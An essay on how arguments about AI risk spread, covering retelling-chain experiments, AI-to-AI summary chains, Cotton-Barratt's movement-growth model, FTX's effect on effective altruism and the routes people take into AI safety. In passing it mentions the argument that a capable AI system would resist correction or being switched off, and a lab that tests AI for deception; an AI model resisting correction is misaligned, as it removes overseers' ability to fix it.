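Political news doesn't follow the pattern suggested by the telephone game, in which a message decays a little with each retelling. *Through the Grapevine* (Carlson 2019), a dissertation that includes an article published in 2018, describes a study of 450 people recruited online in July 2015 and arranged in chains of three. The first person read a *New York Times* article about the 2016 presidential candidates and wrote a message about them for people they had discussed politics with. The second person read that message and wrote another, and the third did the same with the second person's message.

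The article had 1,659 words and 228 separate pieces of information. The first message averaged 53 words and contained about 3 per cent of the information. After that the messages shrank only slightly, to 47 words and then 43. Carlson's coders counted about 65 distortions at the first step but only 8 or 9 at each of the next two.

"Distortion" has a broad meaning here. Under the coding scheme, changing "17 Republicans" to "many Republicans" counted as distortion, although the new version was true. Outright falsehoods were rare. The two coders disagreed too often for the exact counts to be reliable, and participants had no particular reason to be thorough. Still, participants left out far more than they got wrong, and most of the omissions occurred when they first condensed a long text.

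A second experiment measured what the recipients learned. Carlson gave a nationally representative sample either a news article about the economy or another person's summary of it. On average, people learned less from the summary. But they learned as much as those who read the article when the summary's writer knew more than they did and supported the same party. Further analysis suggested that the writer's knowledge was the main reason. This supports one part of the case for high-fidelity transmission, since a well-informed person can apparently summarise without readers learning much less, but it gives less support to a general distrust of short messages.

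### Chains of AI systems

Many people now first encounter an argument in an AI-written summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what happens when AI systems relay texts to one another in chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains for each version of the material. A final step rewrote the text for a human reader, and about 200 people per study then read either the original or the rewritten version.

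| Material | After 100 relays | Effect on human readers |
|---|---|---|
| A 195-word news report on library renovations | About 9 of 26 details survived, in some 50 words | Correct answers to factual questions fell from 81 to 42 per cent |
| Ten texts on artificial sweeteners, from very hedged to absolutely certain | All ended near 4.4 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness | They found the relayed texts more credible |
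| A text giving three views on the use of personal data | On average, fewer than one of the three views survived | They found it less fair to different perspectives and felt they understood the issue less well |
| Competing arguments about housing and campus speakers | Strong arguments kept 25 per cent of their key phrases, weak ones 14 per cent | For the campus text, ratings of balance fell from 6.5 to 4.5 out of 7 |
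| Emotional posts about a change of job | Intense feeling faded, and disgust almost disappeared | They found the posts less genuine |

The news report lost most of its details within 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but half of the hedges and attributed claims disappeared after one step. The models made cautious texts about sweeteners bolder and extreme ones milder. An AI summary might therefore make 10 per cent and 90 per cent estimates of catastrophe sound similar, although Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test texts about AI risk.

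The model also handled fear differently than people did. Anxious posts remained recognisably anxious in 96 per cent of chains, but in 27 per cent after the one step that rewrote them for a human reader, when more than half sounded hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model treats being helpful to a person as being positive. If so, people may come away from a chatbot with a calm list of considerations about AI risk, but remember little except the worry after hearing about it from a worried friend.

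The experimental set-up caused some of the loss. The researchers used one model and told it to pass on what was important, so it was following instructions when it shortened the text. They scored the political arguments by looking for particular phrases or close variants, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. Hardly anyone reads a summary that has been retold a hundred times. The details lost in the first step or two are a more realistic concern, though a reader who notices a gap can ask the chatbot about it. People who read the shortened news report rated it less informative than people who read the original rated theirs. But people trusted the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more than the originals, so they had no similar sign that something was missing.

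### From chains to broadcasts

When millions of people watch the same interview, they all hear it directly, so errors can't build up through retelling. If the speaker or the programme's editor garbles the argument, everyone hears the same garbled version, and one correction could in principle address it. When people pass a message along in separate chains, each chain ends up with a different version, as the triclosan experiment showed, so there are many different misunderstandings to correct.

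The first step of Carlson's chains is the closest match to a broadcast, but the 3 per cent figure is easy to misuse. It measures what people chose to write to someone else, and a person who writes 53 words may remember much more. Retelling also begins when viewers discuss what they have seen. Outside the laboratory, though, they can hear several versions, compare them and choose whom to believe, while Carlson's participants had one message from an anonymous stranger.

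Readers can also go back to a written source, and Jagiello and Hills tested how much that helps. They split each chain at the sixth person, who in one branch saw only the fifth person's message and in the other also read the original articles. Those who read the articles distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent for those who didn't. Their messages about nuclear energy were still much more negative than the ones at the start of the chain, and not measurably less negative than those in the other branch. With only seven nuclear chains, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The experiment also gave people the articles directly, whereas someone who sees a post about AI risk has to decide to open the link.

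## Why the growth model put goodwill before publicity

Whether someone opens a link depends partly on how they feel about the person who posted it. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled movements around such feelings. He wrote the paper for the Global Priorities Project, a research group within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Vaughan later drew on it in the fidelity essay. Max Dalton, who was running CEA in 2022, commented under Cotton-Barratt's original announcement that this line of thinking had influenced a lot of community building, "mostly for better".

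### Awareness and inclination

The model places each person on a chart. The horizontal axis is awareness, meaning how much the person knows about the movement. The vertical axis is inclination, meaning how favourably they feel about it, or would feel after learning more. Members, who know the movement well and like it, are in the top right corner, and informed opponents are in the bottom right. As word spreads, people move to the right, and some also drift up or down. Cotton-Barratt expected a growing movement to end up in one of four states.

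| End state | What happens | Cotton-Barratt's example | What to work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement is big enough to do all the useful work, and people drift away | Fundraising for a specific project | Awareness |
| Collapse | People turn against the movement, or lose enthusiasm and stop recruiting | Marxism | Avoiding anything that might cause it |
| Controversy | Nearly everyone knows about the movement, some join and many disagree | Abortion | Inclination |
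| Acceptance | Supporting the movement becomes normal | Ending the use of lead in consumer products | Awareness |

Publicity, in his terms, raises awareness among many people, whatever they end up feeling, as when newspapers report a stunt. Advocacy reaches fewer people and tries to make them like the movement more. His example of advocacy was a persuasive opinion piece in a newspaper, so the model gives no reason to prefer private channels to mass ones. CEA needed Vaughan's separate claim about lost nuance to justify moving away from the media.

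If a movement will reach the same size whatever anyone does, publicity is usually better than advocacy because it gets the movement there sooner. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism would most likely become controversial, and that a controversial movement's final size depends on how many people like what they hear about it. He therefore advised effective altruists to prefer advocacy, to avoid moralising and needless controversy, and to win over respected communicators early.

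### What a recruit is worth

Cotton-Barratt assumed that members recruit other members, so an extra recruit today makes all later growth happen slightly earlier. This gives a simple formula:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth is brought forward

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by one day. Over the long run, it therefore spends one day less at its present size and one day more at its full size, a gain of 90,000 person-days. That is about 250 years of one person's work, so each extra recruit adds about 25 years.

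The answer depends heavily on the movement's eventual size. A recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement levels off at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it reaches 10 million. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism might have millions of members within twenty to fifty years. He estimated that it had about 3,000 in 2015 and was growing by 10 people a day, which would have added about 36,500 over the next decade. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people were actively involved in CEA's programmes in 2025. That count and Cotton-Barratt's figures measure different things, but the estimates that assume a movement of millions now look much too high.

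### The cost of a stunt

In the second example, a movement of 10,000 is again growing by 10 people a day but is heading for one million. A stunt would bring in 300 people, which is a month's growth, but would put off 1 per cent of everyone who might ever join. It looks like a bargain at first, since 1 per cent of the present membership is only 100 people. Over the long run it is a bad deal:

- **Gain:** 990,000 people × 30 days, or about 81,000 person-years.
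- **Loss:** 10,000 people × 20 years, or 200,000 person-years, if one counts the twenty years after the movement reaches full size.

The stunt's gains and losses cancel out if it puts off about 4,000 people, or 0.4 per cent of the eventual membership. No ordinary survey could detect a loss that small, so neither the organisers nor their critics could check who was right.

Cotton-Barratt also showed how a slight change in attitudes could have a large effect. Suppose that people's inclination to join a movement follows a bell curve across a billion people, and that only those at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join. The movement would have 72,000 members. If it became slightly more appealing and the threshold fell to 3.7, it would gain another 35,000, almost half as many again. The effect is large because small movements draw their members from the far end of the curve, where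 a slight shift changes membership by a large proportion.

### Do bad impressions last and spread?

The stunt does so much damage in the example because Cotton-Barratt assumed that the people it puts off stay put off. In a separate estimate, he valued a new member at about $300,000 of later work and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion at about $600,000. When he assumed instead that opinions fade over time and as they pass from person to person, the second figure fell to $150,000. Annoying one person therefore cancels out two recruits if impressions last, but only half a recruit if they fade. He admitted that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but they show how much the result depends on this assumption.

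An early commenter on the paper doubted several of its premises, and thought that inclination might be very hard to change, that people may overestimate how much those around them affect their views, and that effective altruism was unlikely to become very large. If the first two points are right, there is less reason to put goodwill ahead of publicity.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was an unplanned test. More than two years later, Jamie E and Moss surveyed about 5,600 American adults for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (*Wave 2 of Pulse*, 2025). Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Judging by people's own explanations of the term, only 1 to 2 per cent knew of effective altruism. Of these, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per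 cent negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 among those who hadn't.

So a bad impression can last for two years, although people who remember FTX may also differ from others in other ways. There is little sign that the bad impression spread. When the researchers described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, 57 per cent reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively. Awareness of FTX was also falling. An earlier review, *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, found that attitudes among those who knew of the movement stayed positive after the collapse and may have improved.

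Participation recovered too. It fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every level the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) tracks, from casual readers to people in jobs it considers high-impact. Part of the decline came from CEA's decision to put growth aside in 2024. In its March 2025 strategy, CEA made growth a priority again but said that it did not want "to boom and bust". It also distinguished brand awareness from brand sentiment, which are marketing terms for Cotton-Barratt's two axes.

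hbesceli (2026), a former CEA employee, thinks these figures miss the real damage. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* describes long-standing members who now call themselves "EA-adjacent", avoid local groups and rarely post on the forum. On this account, the movement lost their trust over FTX, and better communications won't restore it, because the movement's own leaders had celebrated Bankman-Fried. On Cotton-Barratt's chart, these people are at the far right and moving down. He thought the opinions of a movement's strongest supporters and opponents mattered most, because they talk about it most. A poll of the general public would hardly register a change among so few people.

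### When growth comes from outside

The formula also assumes that members bring in most of the new members. Cotton-Barratt warned that a recruit would be worth much less if growth came mainly from something else, such as a new technology, political events or a related movement. If outside events brought in everybody, a recruit would contribute only their own work.

All three have happened with AI. Once ChatGPT came out, people could form a view of AI by using it. By early 2025, 62 per cent of American adults had heard of OpenAI, 7 percentage points more than in the previous summer, while awareness of effective altruism hadn't changed measurably. About as many people recognised MacAskill or Bostrom as recognised a name the researchers had made up. AI safety has since become a movement of its own. According to MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, its rise and the speed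 of AI progress have led some people to regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that will fade away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.)

Outside events now largely determine growth, so the stunt gains less by speeding it up, but it still loses the people it puts off. Cotton-Barratt made a similar point when he wrote that changing a movement's final state could matter a great deal even if outside events drove its growth. But outside events also affect how people feel about AI. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day, or who has lost work to one, has reasons for their opinion that didn't come from effective altruists. A clumsy campaign probably does less lasting damage to that person's opinion than to the opinion of someone who has never thought about the subject.

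Silence has also become more harmful since ChatGPT, because people now form opinions about AI before any careful advocate reaches them. Advocacy still makes sense, but waiting for a better moment makes much less sense. Cotton-Barratt's advice was ambiguous on this point. He wanted effective altruists to persuade people, but also to present themselves as something society obviously regards as good, and the second is hard to do while telling people that AI may kill them.

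### Existential risk and small communities

Cotton-Barratt's main example was global poverty, but he treated existential risk differently. Charities that fight poverty could already point to programmes that worked. Work on existential risk had few comparable successes, and he thought this limited attention to it more than a lack of publicity did. He therefore recommended research that demonstrated credible ways to help, even if other research would reduce the risk more in the short term. On this view, an advocate in 2015 who perfectly explained the first four claims of the AI risk argument would still have struggled with the fifth, that certain actions would lower the risk.

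Cotton-Barratt also thought that avoiding opponents was especially important where success depends on policy, since a small group that nobody opposes may achieve more than a larger one with vocal enemies. On his model, people who want AI legislation need goodwill even more than researchers do, and the mass publicity they often conclude they need helps them only if it doesn't create too many enemies.

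In a foreword added in November 2017, Cotton-Barratt acknowledged leaving out an important cost. The larger a movement gets, the more effort its members spend on communicating and coordinating. Extra work on a problem also tends to achieve less than the work before it, so a movement that doubles in size may achieve much less than twice as much. People also differ in how much they can contribute. For some problems, the best community might therefore include as many as possible of the people very well placed to help and few others, which "might in practice mean quite a small community". Global poverty was an exception, because it benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

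The foreword also weakens the stunt example. Suppose that a movement's value grows with the square root of its size, so that doubling the membership adds about 41 per cent to its value. The loss from the stunt is then only about a third larger than the gain, instead of two and a half times as large, because losing members matters less when each extra member adds little. The main concern is then whether the stunt puts off the few people the movement most needs, which the model can't represent because it counts everyone equally.

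### How big should the movement be?

The people closest to effective altruism have never agreed on its ideal size. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), a set of interviews, one contributor wanted to reach "100% of everybody". Another wanted only people in the top 10% for altruism and the top 1% for performance in their field. If those two traits are independent, that is one person in a thousand, or about 8 million people worldwide, which is still far more than the movement has now.

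The fullest argument for expansion is an essay from July 2022, *Making Effective Altruism Enormous*, which puts the movement at no more than 10,000 committed people and calls it at least a thousand times too small. Funding every charitable programme that clearly beats giving cash to the poor would take tens of billions of dollars a year. There aren't enough sympathetic billionaires to cover that, so the money would have to come from very large numbers of people who keep ordinary jobs and give perhaps 10 per cent of their income. Americans donate about half a trillion dollars a year, so even a modest improvement in where it goes would do a lot of good. The essay also argues that losing "a few percent" of its nuance probably wouldn't hurt the movement badly, and that insulting potential allies did it more harm.

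This argument is strong when applied to money but weaker where a cause needs a few specialists. Several people who replied to the essay wanted a very large movement for effective giving and a separate, smaller one for careers. Something like this split had already happened by accident. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, a collection of replies to an essay on why the movement had stopped growing, attributes part of the slowdown to its shift from earning to give to a search for talented staff. A movement that mainly wants researchers turns away most people, almost any of whom could have been useful as donors.

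Growth can also change what a movement stands for. Cotton-Barratt noted that dropping unpopular ideas would help a movement grow but might remove what made it valuable. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, developed this into an argument against what she called the big tent, in which members may support any cause they value as long as they do it effectively. One of her imaginary donors funds reproductive health care for very poor women abroad, another funds it in the United States, and a third supports his sister's organisation in a wealthy town. A movement that accepts the first two because they follow their values has no principled reason to reject the third. Berg concluded that effective altruism has to keep a single standard, the good of everyone counted impartially, even if this limits its appeal.

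The organiser of a university group in Colombia described the same difficulty from experience. Members agreed in principle that they should compare causes by size, neglect and tractability, but then found reasons to prefer the local causes they already cared about. The organiser couldn't see what difference effective altruism had made to the members' plans.

Supporters of slow growth may still want the movement to become large. One of them replied to the 2022 essay that a community might keep its nuance while growing by 30 per cent a year, but not while tripling every year. At 30 per cent it would be 500,000 times larger after fifty years. Growth would level off long before then, and the commenter thought that the movement's final size would depend on its impression on people who never joined. This is Cotton-Barratt's argument, with the impression made through conversations in local groups.

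hbesceli objects to growth targets even when growth is slow. While running CEA's grants to local groups between 2018 and 2021, hbesceli judged the groups largely by whether their members went on to jobs that CEA recognised as potentially high-impact. Organisers therefore had a reason to steer people towards those jobs whether or not they suited them, and their own funding depended on the answer to a question that was supposed to be open. Slow growth gives people time to think, but that doesn't help much if the organiser has already decided what they should conclude.

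### If there is little time left

Arguments for patience assume there will be time to benefit from it. At 30 per cent a year, the thousandfold growth that the 2022 essay called for would take 26 years. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) sets out a possible timeline for a local AI safety group. The organisers might need two years to develop good programmes and two more to expand them, then run them for five. Members would take five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing research, bringing the total to nineteen years. However, one commenter pointed out that many leading safety researchers had produced useful work within about a year of starting.

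Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note published in January, considers three dates by which AI systems might fully automate AI research. It puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued from the start of 2026, the community would have grown this much by each date:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | At 10 per cent a year | At 25 per cent a year |
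|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 2035 | 2.6 times | 9.3 times |
| 2045 | 6.7 times | 87 times |

If the earliest date is right, slow growth achieves almost nothing, and Forethought considers student outreach much less valuable than it would be with a later date. It thinks people who can already do useful research or policy work should probably focus on the short scenarios, while money may do more good in the longer ones, when there is time to build organisations that can spend it.

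Short timelines also reverse the result of the stunt example. A movement of 10,000 that gains ten recruits a day is growing by about 36 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take about fifteen years to reach one million, and about eight more before the people lost to the stunt outweighed the month gained. By this arithmetic, anyone who expects the outcome to be settled within ten years should take the 300 recruits. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this in 2015. He listed cases in which raising awareness should come first, including those where early work matters much more than later work.

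But that isn't enough to justify a mass movement, because new recruits also need time to become useful. An anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours thought short timelines were a reason against a mass movement and long ones a reason for it. If the leaders expected the world to change beyond recognition within ten years, the contributor reasoned, they would probably not admit it in their public outreach, which would end up "quite deceptive". With more time, a movement has to pass its ideas on to younger people or it will die out. The contributor admitted that uncertainty about timelines left the community ambivalent, but thought ambivalence might still be better than committing to one course.

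Leong's commenters drew a distinction that the model lacks. Thomas Woodside wrote that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter at all, but talking to technology executives, policymakers and established researchers followed a different timetable. These people can act within months, so their goodwill is worth having even on the shortest timelines. An advocate who makes a bad impression on them has little time to correct it.

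## Long reading and personal contact as the way in

A few good conversations may be enough for an executive or an official, but people who made AI risk their career usually entered the field more slowly. The standard route began with a text, often one a friend recommended, followed by more reading, a course or discussion group, one-to-one conversations with people in the field, a conference or workshop, and finally a job. Few people took every step in that order.

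Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, collected several histories of people entering the field while funding training programmes at Coefficient Giving. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and started research on the side in 2022 with a grant. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, about eight years after he was given the book.

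Experience in other fields doesn't necessarily make AI safety easier to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience who called the move the most complicated career change they had made.

### The long texts and the courses

The Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, run to well over half a million words in their collected edition. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel he serialised online between 2010 and 2015, has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, which take 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Its Harry has grown up on science and tries to investigate magic by experiment, and the plot illustrates many of the reasoning errors that the essays explain. Neither work is mainly about AI, but Transformer reports that many of the most prominent safety researchers credit the novel and Yudkowsky's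 writing on existential risk with helping to bring them into the field.

Courses put this kind of reading on a schedule. In AI Safety Fundamentals, the best-known course, participants read for a few hours a week over about two months and met in small groups to discuss it. BlueDot Impact came to run the online version, and student groups ran their own. One of Asya's subjects joined the Harvard group's version, made most of his close friends there, met a researcher at the group's retreat and later worked at that researcher's organisation. Many participants treated the course as a step towards a job. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the vast majority of 61 respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next.

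### What the reading was for

An argument can sound ridiculous because the speaker has skipped the steps that make it reasonable. Yudkowsky called this gap inferential distance. In a 2007 essay, he wrote that "if you don't recurse far enough, you're just talking to yourself", meaning that a speaker has to go back until they reach something the listener already accepts (quoted in Gleiberman, 2023, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*).

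When told that a capable AI system would resist correction, a listener who thinks of software as a list of instructions will reply that nobody would write an instruction to resist. The speaker then has to explain how developers train AI systems. A one-hour talk can cover that, but it can't also change how the listener thinks about evidence and probability, which is where the Sequences start.

A long text or a course can also address objections in order. Someone who asks in the second week why people wouldn't just switch the system off can get an answer in the third, while a newspaper reader with the same question may stop reading.

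Length also put people off, and some in the movement saw this as an advantage. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications for MIRI, suggested in 2016 that the young movement might gain more by filtering for people who can "seriously examine ideas even when they're weird" than for people who can appreciate the case for malaria nets. On this view, long and strange reading is useful even if it teaches nothing, because it selects for people willing to take strange ideas seriously.

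### Teaching or selection

If people who finish the Sequences reason carefully about AI, the essays may have taught them to, or careful people may be more likely to finish. Suppose finishers score 80 out of 100 on a test of the AI risk argument and people who gave up score 50. If both groups would have scored 50 beforehand, the reading raised the finishers' scores by 30 points. If the finishers would already have scored 75, it raised their scores by five, and most of the gap comes from differences in who finishes.

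If long texts teach readers a lot, it would make sense for anyone who wants more people to understand AI risk to get more people to read them, perhaps by paying them to finish. If the texts mostly select people who would have understood the arguments anyway, a short, difficult test might find the same people in an afternoon.

Testing readers before and after they read would help, although keen readers also learn from other sources in the meantime. An oversubscribed course could do better by admitting suitable applicants by lottery and, a year later, testing both those it admitted and those it turned away. Everyone in the comparison would have been keen enough to apply, so a difference in scores would come from the course. To measure selection, researchers could test people first, randomly give them a long or short version of the same argument, and see whether those who finished the long one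 had started with higher scores.

The existing evidence is much weaker, because it comes from people who got in. Rose warns in *Introduction & Takeaways*, a report on a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey, that the data are mainly about success stories and capture very little about people who started down the path and then left.

Individual histories offer some evidence for both selection and teaching. One of Asya's subjects had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well, before he knew that anyone worked on the problem, which looks like selection. Another joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and argued repeatedly with friends there before taking an interest in AI safety, which looks like teaching, though by friends. The co-leader of MATS read the Harry Potter novel and LessWrong at school but didn't expect advanced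 AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism, around 2020.

Even people who understand and accept the argument may not act on it. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety* describes rationalists who believe in the cause but always have a reason to leave the work to others. Asya speculates that workshops and courses help because meeting others at the same stage makes changing careers seem possible to people who had treated the subject as abstract. If that's right, long reading and personal contact have different effects, so neither can replace the other.

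### How people say they came in

Effective altruists have surveyed themselves regularly since 2014. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* puts the number of respondents to the 2024 survey at roughly 1,850. Of these, 17.9 per cent said they first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. In the *EA Survey 2022*, the figures were 22.6, 13.5 and 13.1 per cent. LessWrong was the leading source in 2014, at 39.1 per cent, but had fallen below 10 per cent by 2024. Excluding TED talks, only 2 per cent of men and 0.4 per cent of women named a video.

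The figures depend partly on who advertised the survey. 80,000 Hours' share drops from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent when the respondents it sent to the survey are excluded.

The 2024 survey also asked what had been important in getting people involved, and let them choose several answers.

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged members (%) | Less engaged members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1 | 55.8 |
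| Personal contact | 60.9 | 26.5 |
| A local or university group | 40.5 | 19.0 |
| A book | 36.1 | 18.3 |
| An EA Global conference | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| A podcast | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist Scott Alexander's blog | 20.6 | 31.0 |

The table makes the effect of personal contact look larger than it is. People who are already committed go to more events and meet more members, so much of the contact may be a result of their engagement. How people first heard of the movement is a fairer comparison, because it came before any engagement. Among highly engaged members, 19.9 per cent first heard of it from a friend, against 15.6 per cent of the others. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, and much smaller than advocates of one-to-one conversation might expect.

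Podcasts can combine the reach of mass media with the depth of slower channels. Of 136 respondents who first heard of the movement on a podcast, half named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, which has a very large audience and lets guests speak at length. It would score well for breadth and depth in Vaughan's model.

Narrower surveys sample a group closer to the people who work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought especially promising to take its 2020 survey, which covered work on the long-term future in general. For 36 per cent of the 217 respondents, first contact with these ideas involved another person, even if a friend only recommended a text. If someone read the Harry Potter novel on a friend's suggestion, loved it and then spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy credited the novel. Only about 2 per cent came in through podcasts, compared with about 7 per cent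 in the movement's general survey that year, probably because the invited group had joined earlier.

Respondents to the 2020 survey also said what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose attributes roughly 40 per cent of the credit to organisations, 30 per cent to particular people, 15 per cent to books and other content, and 10 per cent to groups and discussion forums. A few authors account for a lot of the share for content. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer each seemed to have had about as much influence through their writing as entire organisations. Respondents were more likely to report bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writing than with the rest.

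In 2023 the same funder asked 329 people, many of whom worked in AI safety, to list, unprompted, the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent, the movement's conferences at 12 per cent and Yudkowsky's writing at 11 per cent. MacAskill's writing was at 5 per cent and Bostrom's at 4 per cent. Only five people named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course, which was still quite new. Asya, who reports these results, gives more weight to the finding that 60 per cent listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder's own team was supporting. That figure is better evidence about people the funder already knew than about the field, because the funder chose the respondents and wanted to know whether its grants had worked.

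*How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with eleven researchers. All of them were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Three said *Superintelligence* had been particularly important to their decision, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing.

LessWrong's readers tend to be young. In its *2022 Survey Results*, 104 of the 185 people who gave their age were under 30. The average age stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014, which suggests that people discover the site when they are young and later leave. Forty hours of reading is easier to fit in at 20 than at 40, so long texts probably select for free time as well as patience. They may also select by sex. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 23.7 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women said LessWrong had been important in getting them involved. Women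 were more likely than men to mention personal contact. Selecting people this way loses some good reasoners for reasons unrelated to their ability.

### The funnel and the Antwerp paper

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) described the whole route as a funnel, a model borrowed from marketing. Many people enter at the top and fewer remain at each later stage. CEA called the stages audience, followers, participants, contributors, core and leadership.

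If 10,000 people hear of the movement, 10 per cent of them follow it, 20 per cent of those take part, 25 per cent of those contribute and 20 per cent of those join the core, the core gains ten people. Doubling any one of these rates doubles the result, so where effort should go depends on which rate is easiest to raise. CEA chose the lower stages, where it thought it could gain most. By 2021 Todd was warning that without more newcomers at the top, the supply of moderately engaged people would run out.

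Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued that newcomers to effective altruism and its committed members were hearing about two different projects. Popular books and articles presented effective altruism as a way of helping the world's poorest people, while committed members talked much more about AI and existential risk. Phrases such as "doing good" and "the most pressing problems" covered both projects, so newcomers could move from one to the other without any change in vocabulary.

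Gleiberman spent four years reading the movement's public websites and forums, and based the paper on 4,836 documents. The best evidence is what members wrote to one another. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, approved of a sister project's practice of talking publicly about lives saved: "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA", because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. The blogger Ozy Brennan disagreed in 2017, complaining that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions full of examples about global poverty, and urged effective altruists to name the cause they thought best.

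The obvious reply is that ideas have to be taught in some order. Mathematics courses don't start with the hardest theorem, and someone who has never compared two charities will struggle to compare charity with preventing extinction. The ambiguity also comes partly from the idea itself, because "do the most good" leads to malaria nets or to AI research depending on what a person believes about the future. Gleiberman quotes one member who took several years to be persuaded about existential risk but "never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Another, Jan Kulveit, agreed with the movement's focus on the far future but was uneasy about its communication, which he thought slightly resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

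Gleiberman anticipated part of this reply and used it to argue against the idea of inferential distance. If each step only has to follow from the last, a patient teacher can lead students from a truism to almost anything, and they may never check the conclusion against reality. The objection has some merit, because small doubts compound along a chain of steps, as they do across Carlsmith's six premises, and a course that secures agreement one week at a time makes that easy to forget.

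Teaching in order is reasonable as long as students know where the course is going. The quotations show that some influential members preferred newcomers not to know, at least at first. They don't show how many people felt misled, and Gleiberman didn't interview members because he expected them to be less candid than they were online. The charge is also weaker for people who joined after 2016, when 80,000 Hours was openly ranking AI first. Later guidance for local groups recommended mentioning the less familiar causes early, so that nobody would feel tricked. A course called AI Safety Fundamentals avoids the problem because its subject is in its name.

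### The route in 2026

Many people now hear about AI risk first and effective altruism later, if at all. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, their introduction is often a public project such as its own podcast, the video channel AI in Context, or *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The channel and the scenario appeared after the 2024 survey, so video is probably more important than that survey suggests.

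People still read the long texts, but they come to them at different points. LessWrong's *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026) directs newcomers to "Highlights from the Sequences", a selection of the core essays. In the same thread, a 19-year-old engineering student from Iraq describes discovering AI safety through LessWrong, getting a place on BlueDot's technical course and reading the Sequences along the way. A behaviour analyst heard about AI risk from a partner who works in the field, and read mostly 80,000 Hours and the works it cites before turning to LessWrong. These people chose to introduce themselves on a forum for readers, so they probably read more than most newcomers do.

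It is unclear whether AI tutors are replacing long reading, because none of these surveys gives figures for people who learned the argument from a chatbot. A chatbot can answer objections as they come up, which was one of the main reasons for long reading, but it is less likely to introduce a student to a future colleague. AI is also making courses cheaper to produce. A course designer who replied to Asya's essay thought that AI tools and volunteer facilitators could do much of the work, leaving the expert to decide what was worth teaching. In Asya's experience, written content has to be exceptionally good to change careers, but programmes and events do not. If so, a mediocre AI-assisted course may still bring people into the field, as long as they meet one another on it.

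## Rapid growth and standards of discussion on LessWrong

People who join a forum mostly learn its norms by reading what others write and noticing which comments win approval. This works while most of what they read comes from members who already know the norms. When newcomers arrive too quickly, they mainly see, copy and vote for one another's comments, and standards can fall even if everyone means well.

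A toy calculation shows why speed matters. At any time:

members still learning = joiners per month × months needed to learn

Imagine a forum with 600 established members, where newcomers who finish learning the norms replace members who leave. Learning takes six months. If 20 people join each month, 120 are still learning, or one for every five established members. But having more learners probably slows learning, because there are fewer good examples to copy. Suppose that learning takes 6 × (1 + learners ÷ 600) months, so it takes twice as long when there are as many learners as established members.

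| Joiners per month | Learners, if learning always takes six months | Learners, if crowding slows learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 150 |
| 50 | 300 | 600 |
| 80 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 600 | Grows without limit |

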